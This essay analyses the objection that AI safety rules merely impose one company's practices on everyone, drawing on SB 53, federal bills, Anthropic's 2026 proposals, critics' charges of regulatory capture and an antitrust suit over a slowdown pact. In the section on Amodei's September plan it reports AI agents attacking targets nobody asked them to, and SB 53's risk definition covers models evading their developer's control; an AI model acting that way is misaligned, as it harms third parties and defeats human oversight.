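# Is AI safety regulation just one actor's way of doing things imposed on everyone?

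## What does the objection say?

Governments have begun to write binding safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence systems. California enacted one such law, SB 53, in September 2025, and members of the US Congress proposed federal rules in 2026. A safety regime is a set of binding rules that someone enforces and that is justified as a way to prevent harm. Some of the companies that build AI systems have asked for rules, which has made critics suspicious. A common expression of this suspicion is the restatement objection, in which a critic restates a proposed rule as one actor's preferred practice that everyone else would have to follow. The objection has no founding author or standard text, and people usually make it in a sentence.

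Suppose a company that builds AI models proposes a law requiring every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. A rival replies that the company already runs such tests and simply wants everyone to do things its way. A third person says the same objection could be made to any law.

In August 2026, David Sacks, an investor and formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", repeated his charge that the AI company Anthropic was engaged in "regulatory capture", using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, had reported the same charge ten months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on X, rejecting the Silicon Valley shorthand that equates regulation with capture and writing that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".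 The journalist Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn granted that large restaurant chains probably find the rules easier to meet than family businesses do, but he noted that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and thought the public was clearly better off with food-safety rules.

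Sacks's charge is stronger than the rival's remark in the imagined exchange. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that is against the public interest. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes it as industry co-opting a regulatory regime to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Incumbents, the firms already established in a market, may gain from rules that burden newcomers. Accusing Anthropic of capture is therefore a claim about consequences, namely who could comply, at what cost, and which competitors would suffer. Evidence can support or weaken that claim, whereas to make the restatement objection the rival only has to notice that the rule resembles what the company does.

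Regulatory capture can occur even when the companies and advocates backing a rule are sincere. The R Street Institute, a think tank, grants that many safety advocates are sincere but expects trouble from a "Bootlegger and Baptist" coalition, in which an industry seeking advantage and a public-interest group seeking protection back the same regulation. Incumbents may then benefit as much as if they had lobbied for the rule directly. Still, a company's support for a rule does not prove capture. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* made this point during the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, noting that even challengers to the big firms were asking government to intervene.

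### The argument in steps

Written out, the restatement objection runs as follows:

1. Rule R matches what actor A already does, or what A wants.
2. So R would impose A's way on everyone.
3. So lawmakers should discount R.

SB 53 is a clear example of the first step. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature stated that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted "frontier AI frameworks", documents that set out how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, as an industry best practice. It added that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient, so reporting had to become mandatory. Critics are therefore right that SB 53 turns certain companies' habits into law. It is less clear that these are *one* company's habits, since the legislature was describing the major developers as a group.

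The "or" in step 1 covers two different situations. A company may want a rule that goes further than its present practice, or it may follow a practice that it would not want the law to require. In September 2026, the large developers disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal that would make them hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. A critic could describe that proposal as the preference of whichever company backed it, whatever the companies were already doing.

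The word "everyone" in step 2 is also imprecise. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and laws usually identify such models by training compute, cost or developer revenue. SB 53 sets the line at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning. A firm that trains nothing above that line has no developer duties under SB 53, and the heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act has the same compute line and two higher tiers. The first covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, and the second raises those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum's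 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the definitions in another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely align with those in the state laws.

Under SB 53, a developer of any size that trains a model above the compute line must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Defenders can overstate the exemption for smaller companies, as Amodei did when he wrote that the law completely exempts those below the $500 million mark.

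Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, also affects a rule's reach. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. If one company's practice became the federal standard under such a clause, no state could add a different standard in those areas. The objection that one actor's way binds everyone would then be stronger than it is against a single state's law.

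The objection can fail at its premise or at the inference from step 2 to step 3. Restating R as somebody's preference is informative about R only if a critic couldn't restate every rule this way. The inference can fail because a rule may match A's practice and still be a good rule. "Discount" is also ambiguous. It could mean that lawmakers should look harder at R, or that they should set R aside, which needs much more support.

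The third person in the imagined exchange attacks the inference by extending the premise to all laws. They argue that every law matches what someone already did or wanted, and that the rival accepts some laws, so such a match cannot be enough reason to reject a law. This reply depends on the premise being true of every law. If some good laws match nobody's prior practice or preference, the rival can answer that the testing rule differs from them in this respect, and the question is then whether that difference matters.

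### Fully general counterarguments

The third person's complaint about the rival is called a fully general counterargument, which is an argument that someone can use to dismiss any conclusion they dislike, whatever the evidence. The phrase appears in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He does not define it, but his stories make the meaning plain.

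Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts claim to be 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this skepticism evenhandedly, including to herself. She replied that it was great and that she would use it all the time. Another acquaintance who had learned the same lesson said that one can't trust experts, then made an elaborate and error-prone forecast of his own. Yudkowsky then told him about disconfirmation bias, the habit of working harder to refute unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, and about how clever people can argue their way around evidence. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man disliked, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer without pointing to a flaw in any particular argument. Yudkowsky wrote that the man had acquired "yet another Fully General Counterargument".

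The essay draws on a 2006 paper in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge confirmed six predictions about how people evaluate political arguments. Subjects with strong views rated supportive arguments more favorably even when the researchers encouraged them to be objective, and seeing an apparently balanced set of arguments made them more polarized. Politically knowledgeable subjects were *more* prone to these biases because they could draw on more knowledge to argue against facts that did not fit their views. People who argue about AI legislation for a living are presumably politically knowledgeable, whichever side they take.

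The accusation "sophisticated arguer" is dangerous because some people do argue cleverly for bad conclusions. But if accusers think of the label only when an intelligent person says something unwelcome, they never have to examine the argument. The restatement objection can be used the same way. A rival can say "you want everyone to do it your way" without asking which tests the law would require or whether they detect anything.

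Yudkowsky's warning applies equally to the person answering the rival's objection, who can dismiss any criticism of regulation as "a fully general counterargument", even when the criticism is substantive. Sacks, for instance, predicted that a federal AI agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval and would handicap the United States against China. These specific forecasts may be wrong, but replying that "one could say that of any law" doesn't answer them.

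The essay's remedy is evenhandedness, which applies directly to lobbying. Anyone who discounts a rule because a company asked for it should be ready to discount an exemption for the same reason. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* points out that OpenAI lobbied in the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which would have subjected them to strict requirements.

### Proving too much

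An argument has a related fault, called proving too much, if accepting it would also establish conclusions that its user rejects. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Proving Too Much* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) gives the example of claiming that nobody can be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi found the same complaint in several nineteenth-century manuals of logic and rhetoric.

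The charge against the restatement objection relies on a parallel case. By the objection's reasoning, a food-safety code that matches what careful restaurants were already doing imposes their way on every restaurant, so lawmakers should discount it. If the rival thinks the food code is sound, some part of the objection must be wrong. As a reader commented under Alexander's post, the charge shows that there is a flaw somewhere but not where it is.

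In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things the charge might mean, and each identifies a different problem with the restatement objection. First, it may mean that the argument is valid but has a false premise. Here that is probably the unstated premise that lawmakers should discount any rule that imposes one actor's way. Second, it may mean that the premises are true but the form is invalid, so step 3 does not follow from step 2. Third, it may mean that the argument offers some support but not conclusive support, in which case A's preference is only a reason for caution.

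All three diagnoses depend on how close the parallel is. In Mizrahi's version of the first, a false premise in the parallel argument is taken to show that the original has one too, but this follows only if the two arguments share that premise. The rival might say that one company wrote the AI rule, whereas no single restaurant wrote the food code, so step 1 is true of the AI rule and false of the food code. The sandwich shop example does not settle whether that is so.

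An argument can prove too much without being fully general, and the reverse is also possible. The argument about God and Bigfoot proves too much, but it applies only to things that nobody can disprove. An anarchist who opposes all law could raise the restatement objection against every rule ever proposed and welcome the result each time. That objection is fully general, because no fact about a particular rule could change the verdict, but it does not prove too much for the anarchist, who finds none of its conclusions unwelcome. *One Man's Modus Ponens* describes how one person may accept the conclusion of a valid argument while another rejects the conclusion and with it one of the premises.

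### Two complaints that sound alike

Critics of AI regulation also complain that "safety" could justify any regime at all. They accuse the regulators' side of using an all-purpose safety argument, an appeal to danger so loose that it would support any regime, including incompatible ones. This is easy to confuse with the complaint that "you want it your way" could be said against any regime, since both concern arguments that apply too widely. But that complaint is about the restatement objection, which is a case *against* rules, while the critics' complaint is about a case *for* them.

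The first complaint has some basis. In July 2026 Amodei and the heads of two competing AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Saying only that AI is dangerous cannot settle that disagreement. Opponents of regulation can appeal just as loosely to the technology's power to support the opposite policy. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize".

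The appeal to danger can be too loose to justify a particular regime, and the retort that its supporters merely want everyone to do things their way can apply to every regime. Suppose one group wants a federal agency to approve every frontier model before release, and another wants developers to publish their own safety frameworks and release models without approval. If each group argues only that AI is dangerous, its argument supports both regimes, which cannot both be law. The retort is true of both groups, so it doesn't help choose between them either. Exposing the flaw in one argument does not fix the other. Choosing between the regimes requires knowing, for example, whether the agency's tests would catch dangerous abilities that developers' own tests miss, and how long approval would take.

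## Who has raised the objection to AI safety rules, and on what grounds?

Critics of AI safety rules seldom stop at the observation that a rule matches what one company does or wants. They usually add a reason why the match should worry lawmakers, and their reasons amount to four versions of the restatement objection:

- Motive: the sponsor of the rule stands to gain from it, so lawmakers should distrust what the sponsor says about the danger.
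- Effect: the rule would burden the sponsor's rivals more than the sponsor, whatever the sponsor intends.
- Authorship: companies should not write the rules that bind them, even if they are sincere.
- Pluralism: no one's view of safety should bind everyone.

Critics often combine these objections, but each needs different evidence. Those who object to the rules' effects or on grounds of pluralism tend to want few rules, while those who object to who wrote the rules often want stricter ones than the companies have proposed.

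### The charge from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to regulate his industry. Nine days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, he warned that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's pending AI law. The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, called this blackmail.

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, argued that some of the chief executives calling for rules stood to profit from a cartel shielded by government from startups and open-source competitors. That October, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture.

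Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thought these companies backed modest rules to head off bolder ones. In *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, she pointed out that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation. It wanted rules for "artificial general intelligence", or for models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Andreessen had the opposite worry, that the companies would get the regulation they asked for.

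The best-known form of the charge came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in June 2025. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang told journalists in Paris that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang said Amodei also believes that AI is too expensive for anyone else to build, and that it will put everyone out of work, which is another reason only Anthropic should build it. Huang himself said that safe development happens in the open. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he had advocated a national transparency standard that would cover Anthropic too. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei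 later called the accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Nvidia responded by accusing him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source".

Anthropic's denial is a good answer to Huang's remark as worded. A standard that requires every large developer to publish its safety practices does not reserve AI for one company, and Huang cited no statement by Amodei to the contrary. The denial does not address the weaker claim that such a standard would suit Anthropic better than others.

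In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in response to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of its founders, described his fear of AI. Sacks objected to the company's motives and also blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had no reason to harm them.

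### What Amodei and the lab employees asked for in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices. In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency was no longer enough and proposed regulating AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei wanted this power limited to the four risks, with safeguards against political favoritism. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted more accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

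In late July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories reasoned that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each party does best by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. The statement was not wholly independent of the employers. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

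On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what Amodei called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. His plan had three steps:

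1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, who work alongside its staff, the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei called on governments "to require other frontier companies to match" it. This is a clear case of a company asking for its own practice to become law. Five days later, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf came close to stating the restatement objection in its pure form. He wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei wants the government to mandate the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and favors regulation "only of the sort that gives Anthropic a comparative advantage".

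However, Anthropic adopted this practice on the day it asked for the mandate, and the match was deliberate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts a safety practice, shows that it is workable, and relies on competition for staff and customers to make other companies copy it. He then proposed five principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them. A company that follows this strategy will always appear to be asking for its own way of doing things. The match therefore does not show whether Anthropic proposed rules to suit its existing practices or adopted those practices because it thought the rules were necessary.

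The November essay did not persuade the critics. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei had "once again" asked the government to impose his own proposed regulations on all frontier companies, and that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### Motive

One can distrust Amodei's motives without thinking he is lying. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence is that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for restraint. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, asked only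 for "a modicum of skepticism" toward Amodei because he is so heavily invested in AI.

Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, defended its signatories in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He complained that some people assign ulterior motives to anyone who advocates any AI regulation at all. He wrote that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere. This is useful testimony, but the people he knows are a fraction of the 1,200 signatories, and it cannot show that the companies endorsed the statement for the same reasons as their employees. O'Callahan also suspected that fear partly motivated the critics, since it would be disturbing if people really believed that things were this serious. This guess about motives is no better supported than the ones he was answering.

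Almost everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips whose export Anthropic wants the government to restrict. When LeCun accused Meta's competitors of seeking regulatory capture, Meta was giving away its models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a trained model. Andreessen and Sacks are technology investors, as is Gavin Baker, whom Amodei answered in August 2026. Lawmakers who discount both sides equally have to rely on evidence that others can check. For example, the cyberattacks that Amodei cited in September involved a competitor's agents, so lawmakers can assess them without relying on Anthropic's account of its own models.

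Joe Lonsdale co-founded the data company Palantir, runs the investment firm 8VC and has invested in Anthropic. At a Reuters event in Austin in September 2026, he said that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and that "we don't want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He objected in particular to people close to the two companies funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. He also said he was proud of his investment and that safety "is a real thing". His objection is harder to discount because an investor in Anthropic would presumably profit if regulation protected it from competition, so on this point he was speaking against his interest. But his firm backs many other technology companies, some of which might prefer lighter rules, and he did not say which provision would create the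 oligopoly.

President Trump drew the opposite conclusion about who would gain. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that he asked why industry leaders would want regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same strict rules cannot both bankrupt the leading companies and entrench them, so critics have to work out a rule's effects before they can infer a motive from it.

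### Effect

Miller makes the most detailed case about the rules' effects. He argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that complex compliance frameworks would add to the burden because Anthropic can hire people to understand them and "a ten-person start-up cannot". He compares this to makers of brand-name drugs designing an approval process for generic drugs that is so expensive that no generic reaches the market. He also argues that restrictions on open-source models would hurt small firms that lack billion-dollar training budgets, and would push commercial users toward paying a company such as Anthropic for access to its models.

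Amodei's August 2026 post rejecting the equation of regulation with capture was a reply to Baker, and is his fullest answer to this version of the objection. Baker had thanked an Anthropic employee for correcting a story, but added that many serious people in Silicon Valley still believed it because it was "consistent with Dario's public messaging". Amodei said it was a "false choice" to think that society must either concentrate AI in a few companies and politicians through regulation or distribute it widely. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemptions in California's laws and Anthropic's proposal to test frontier models more rigorously than models behind the frontier. He also said that his preferred way of pacing development would restrain only the very best models and leave alone the companies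 that were catching up.

This is a good answer to the ten-person startup's objection, since such a firm is very unlikely to train a model above the compute threshold in Amodei's June proposal and so would not have to pay for the tests. It is a weaker answer to Miller's point about open-source models, because a small firm that builds its product on another company's freely available model could suffer if the government blocked that model's release, even if the firm itself were exempt from every duty. Amodei supports testing such models once they approach the frontier, and says that good rules can leave room for them. How much room would depend on the threshold and on how many models failed the tests.

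Amodei has also been inconsistent about whether a slowdown would hurt frontier labs. In August he wrote that pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". In September he wrote that a coordinated strategy would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that slowing down together hurts a lab less than slowing down alone. But a lab that gives up no advantage sacrifices less than the August post implied. The July statement also did not promise to leave challengers unconstrained, and Amodei was careful to attribute that exemption to Anthropic's preferred implementation.

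Miller and Amodei also start from different baselines. Miller compares a regulated market with one in which small developers compete freely and produce the next breakthroughs. Amodei believes that AI concentrates power even without regulation, because models improve with more computing power and few companies can afford enough of it. He thinks giving models away shifts power to whoever owns the most chips, roughly the same companies. If he is right, the market could be concentrated under a rule that didn't cause the concentration. Deciding between them would take evidence on compliance costs and market entry, which neither man supplied.

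In 2023, West objected to thresholds that spared the products companies were already selling. That objection applies less well now, because Amodei's November principles include risk assessments for commercially released models. Thresholds still attract suspicion because a high one can spare both small firms, as Amodei says, and a large firm's existing products, as West said.

### Authorship

Critics on the left generally accept that AI needs binding rules, but they object to AI companies helping to write them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in *The New Republic*, Timothy Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but urged readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The technology writer Brian Merchant took a harder line in October, when Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. In *We cannot under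 any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) wrote that the company was "trying to write its own laws". He wanted the public to reject the proposals of all the AI firms.

Karpf explains best why it should matter who writes the rules, even when the writers mean well. He thinks AI companies should not design the rules that will govern them, because the details decide whether a rule works and the industry will get them wrong in predictable ways. His example is the evaluators who have desks at Anthropic. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit those supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

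He then asks who would pay the AI evaluators. He argues that matching Anthropic's salaries would require money from funders who are deeply invested in the company, while evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. He also cites another writer's criticism that Anthropic could revoke any authority held over it by METR, the evaluation organization that Amodei named as an example.

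Lawmakers could fix these specific defects. A statute could fund evaluators from a levy on developers, restrict them from taking jobs at the companies they inspect, and give a public agency the power to punish companies that shut them out. Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The June essay proposes giving the government power to block models, and the September essay calls on governments to require outside evaluation. But until a government acts, Anthropic's commitment to its evaluators is voluntary, and the criticism fully applies to it.

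Unlike the other versions, the authorship objection is much weaker if an independent legislature considers the same question and arrives at a similar rule. Critics such as Karpf would expect a different rule. He cites Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Amodei's plan does not rely on such liability.

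### Pluralism

Some critics would object to AI safety rules no matter who wrote them, because they think nobody knows enough to do it. Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, took this position early. She did not know whether AI would bring a four-hour workweek or destroy humanity, but she was "supremely confident" that no one else knew either. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024) asked why politicians would find the way forward first if the best technologists could not see it. Huang's preference for building AI "in the open" fits this view, because many outsiders could then examine a system and reach their own conclusions instead of relying on one company's assurance that it was safe.

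Amodei has conceded much of this argument. In his June essay, he acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make complicated tradeoffs, a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. He writes that Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. When the company gives itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Laws are much harder to revise than a company's voluntary policy.

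For that reason Amodei supported only transparency rules in 2025. He now believes the risks are clear enough for binding tests. His main evidence is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that frontier models pose risks to cybersecurity. His disagreement with Mangu-Ward is therefore partly about timing. Someone who accepted her argument in early 2024 could accept testing models for cyberattack abilities in 2026 while rejecting a rule about a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure.

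In his August exchange with Baker, Amodei gave a second answer, which does not depend on what anyone knows about AI. He argued that fair institutions can spread power by placing it "in ideas rather than people". He compared them to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. The comparison supports impartial procedures, but it does not establish that an AI regulator would have them, or settle who may legitimately decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

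### The antitrust dispute

In the second step of Amodei's September plan, rival companies would agree to limit their progress. This raised a legal problem because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or for legislation. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

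On September 18, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions worth less. They have no leaked emails or minutes, but argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the antitrust risk. They seek an injunction and damages of three times the value of the harm.

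The subscribers oppose a private agreement among competitors, not safety rules in general. Stan notes that they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani reports that they accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. A private agreement is not a safety regime in the sense used here, because no public authority would make it binding or enforce it.

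Others objected to the exemption itself. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to the most powerful companies in history. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a "ruse" but proposed its own structure for safety talks. In October the Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 said the companies wanted a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The cartel charge is much stronger against that than against the narrow waiver for safety conversations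 in Amodei's essay.

On September 4, eight days before Amodei's essay, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws also called for coordination. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged all frontier labs to agree on a framework for pacing development. These legislators had already imposed duties on the labs, so their request is hard to dismiss as a company's attempt to escape competition. The companies may still have had their own reasons to cooperate, and by Lehane's account their talks may have begun before the letter.

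In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts it had asked about safety agreements among AI companies. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another opposed an exemption because US antitrust law has long disfavored such exemptions. The same expert thought the major developers had shown that their incentives would not keep frontier AI safe, and that the government should therefore regulate them in advance.

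## Can every proposed rule be restated as one actor's preference?

Critics mostly argue from the premise that a rule matches what some company or movement does or wants. Defenders of regulation reply that every rule does. Which side is right depends on what the match consists of.

Every proposed rule can be restated trivially as something somebody wants, because somebody had to propose it. Even a compromise that is nobody's first choice has backers who prefer it to the alternatives. Since this restatement fits every proposal, a lawmaker learns nothing about a particular rule from it.

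In a substantive restatement, the claim is that the rule copies one firm's practice and that the firm's competitors must change to match. Checking this claim requires naming the firm, comparing the rule with what the firm does, and finding out what its competitors do. The firm also has to be one that the rule covers. Otherwise, a ban on frontier AI development would count as imposing bakeries' practices on OpenAI, because every bakery already complies with it.

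The table applies the substantive test to five regimes. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The last two are proposals that exist in several versions.

| Regime | What it requires | Who prefers it | Who must change | Does the substantive restatement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | Developers obey general law, such as contract and liability law | Some libertarians and technology investors | No developer | No |
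| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks; all frontier developers publish transparency reports and report critical incidents | Anthropic, AI safety groups, labor unions | Mainly developers that disclosed little | Partly: several firms already published frameworks, and each writes its own |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, with faster incident reports, a filed disclosure statement and fees | Its sponsors and the governor, after a compromise | Every large frontier developer, to some degree | Partly, for the same reason, but the additions copy no firm |
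| Mandatory third-party testing before release | Outsiders test each frontier model; in Amodei's version, the government may block one that fails | Anthropic; the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also back independent testing | Every frontier developer, including Anthropic | Partly: for outside access, but not for the power to block |
| A halt to frontier development | Developers stop building more capable models | Some campaigners | Every frontier developer | No |

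### California's SB 53

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires large frontier developers (those above both its compute and revenue thresholds) to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects. The subjects include how developers decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, reduce that danger, and protect unreleased model weights from theft.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

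Large developers must review their frameworks every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

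The best evidence that the bill's rules can be restated as one actor's preference comes from Anthropic's endorsement of it. Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Its examples were its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it evaluates and reduces risks as its models improve, and its system cards, which describe what each model can and cannot do. The law also lets a developer meet its duty to publish a transparency report by putting the required information in a system card.

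But Anthropic also said in its endorsement that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. If so, several competitors already followed the practice, and the companies that disclosed less had to change most. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the documents developers publish with their models "vary widely in detail and depth". Anthropic warned that, without the law, competition could tempt labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. The law limits Anthropic too, by making it harder for the company to cut back its own.

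The content of the frameworks is stronger evidence against the restatement. The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers choose their own danger thresholds, tests and safeguards, so SB 53 holds Anthropic and OpenAI each to its own way of doing things. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, under the penalty clause reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

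One clause could make the frameworks more alike by requiring developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The practices of the best-known firms could gradually become the expected ones. At present the pressure is weak, because developers only have to describe their approach and are encouraged, but not required, to match best practice in their transparency reports.

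The bill's history doesn't suggest that one company dictated it. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer among several dozen registered supporters. Many of its ideas came from a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In arguing for disclosure, the group pointed to the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. Its case did not rest on what Anthropic was doing.

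Legislators also changed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The last change spared mid-sized developers, who would be among Anthropic's more likely challengers.

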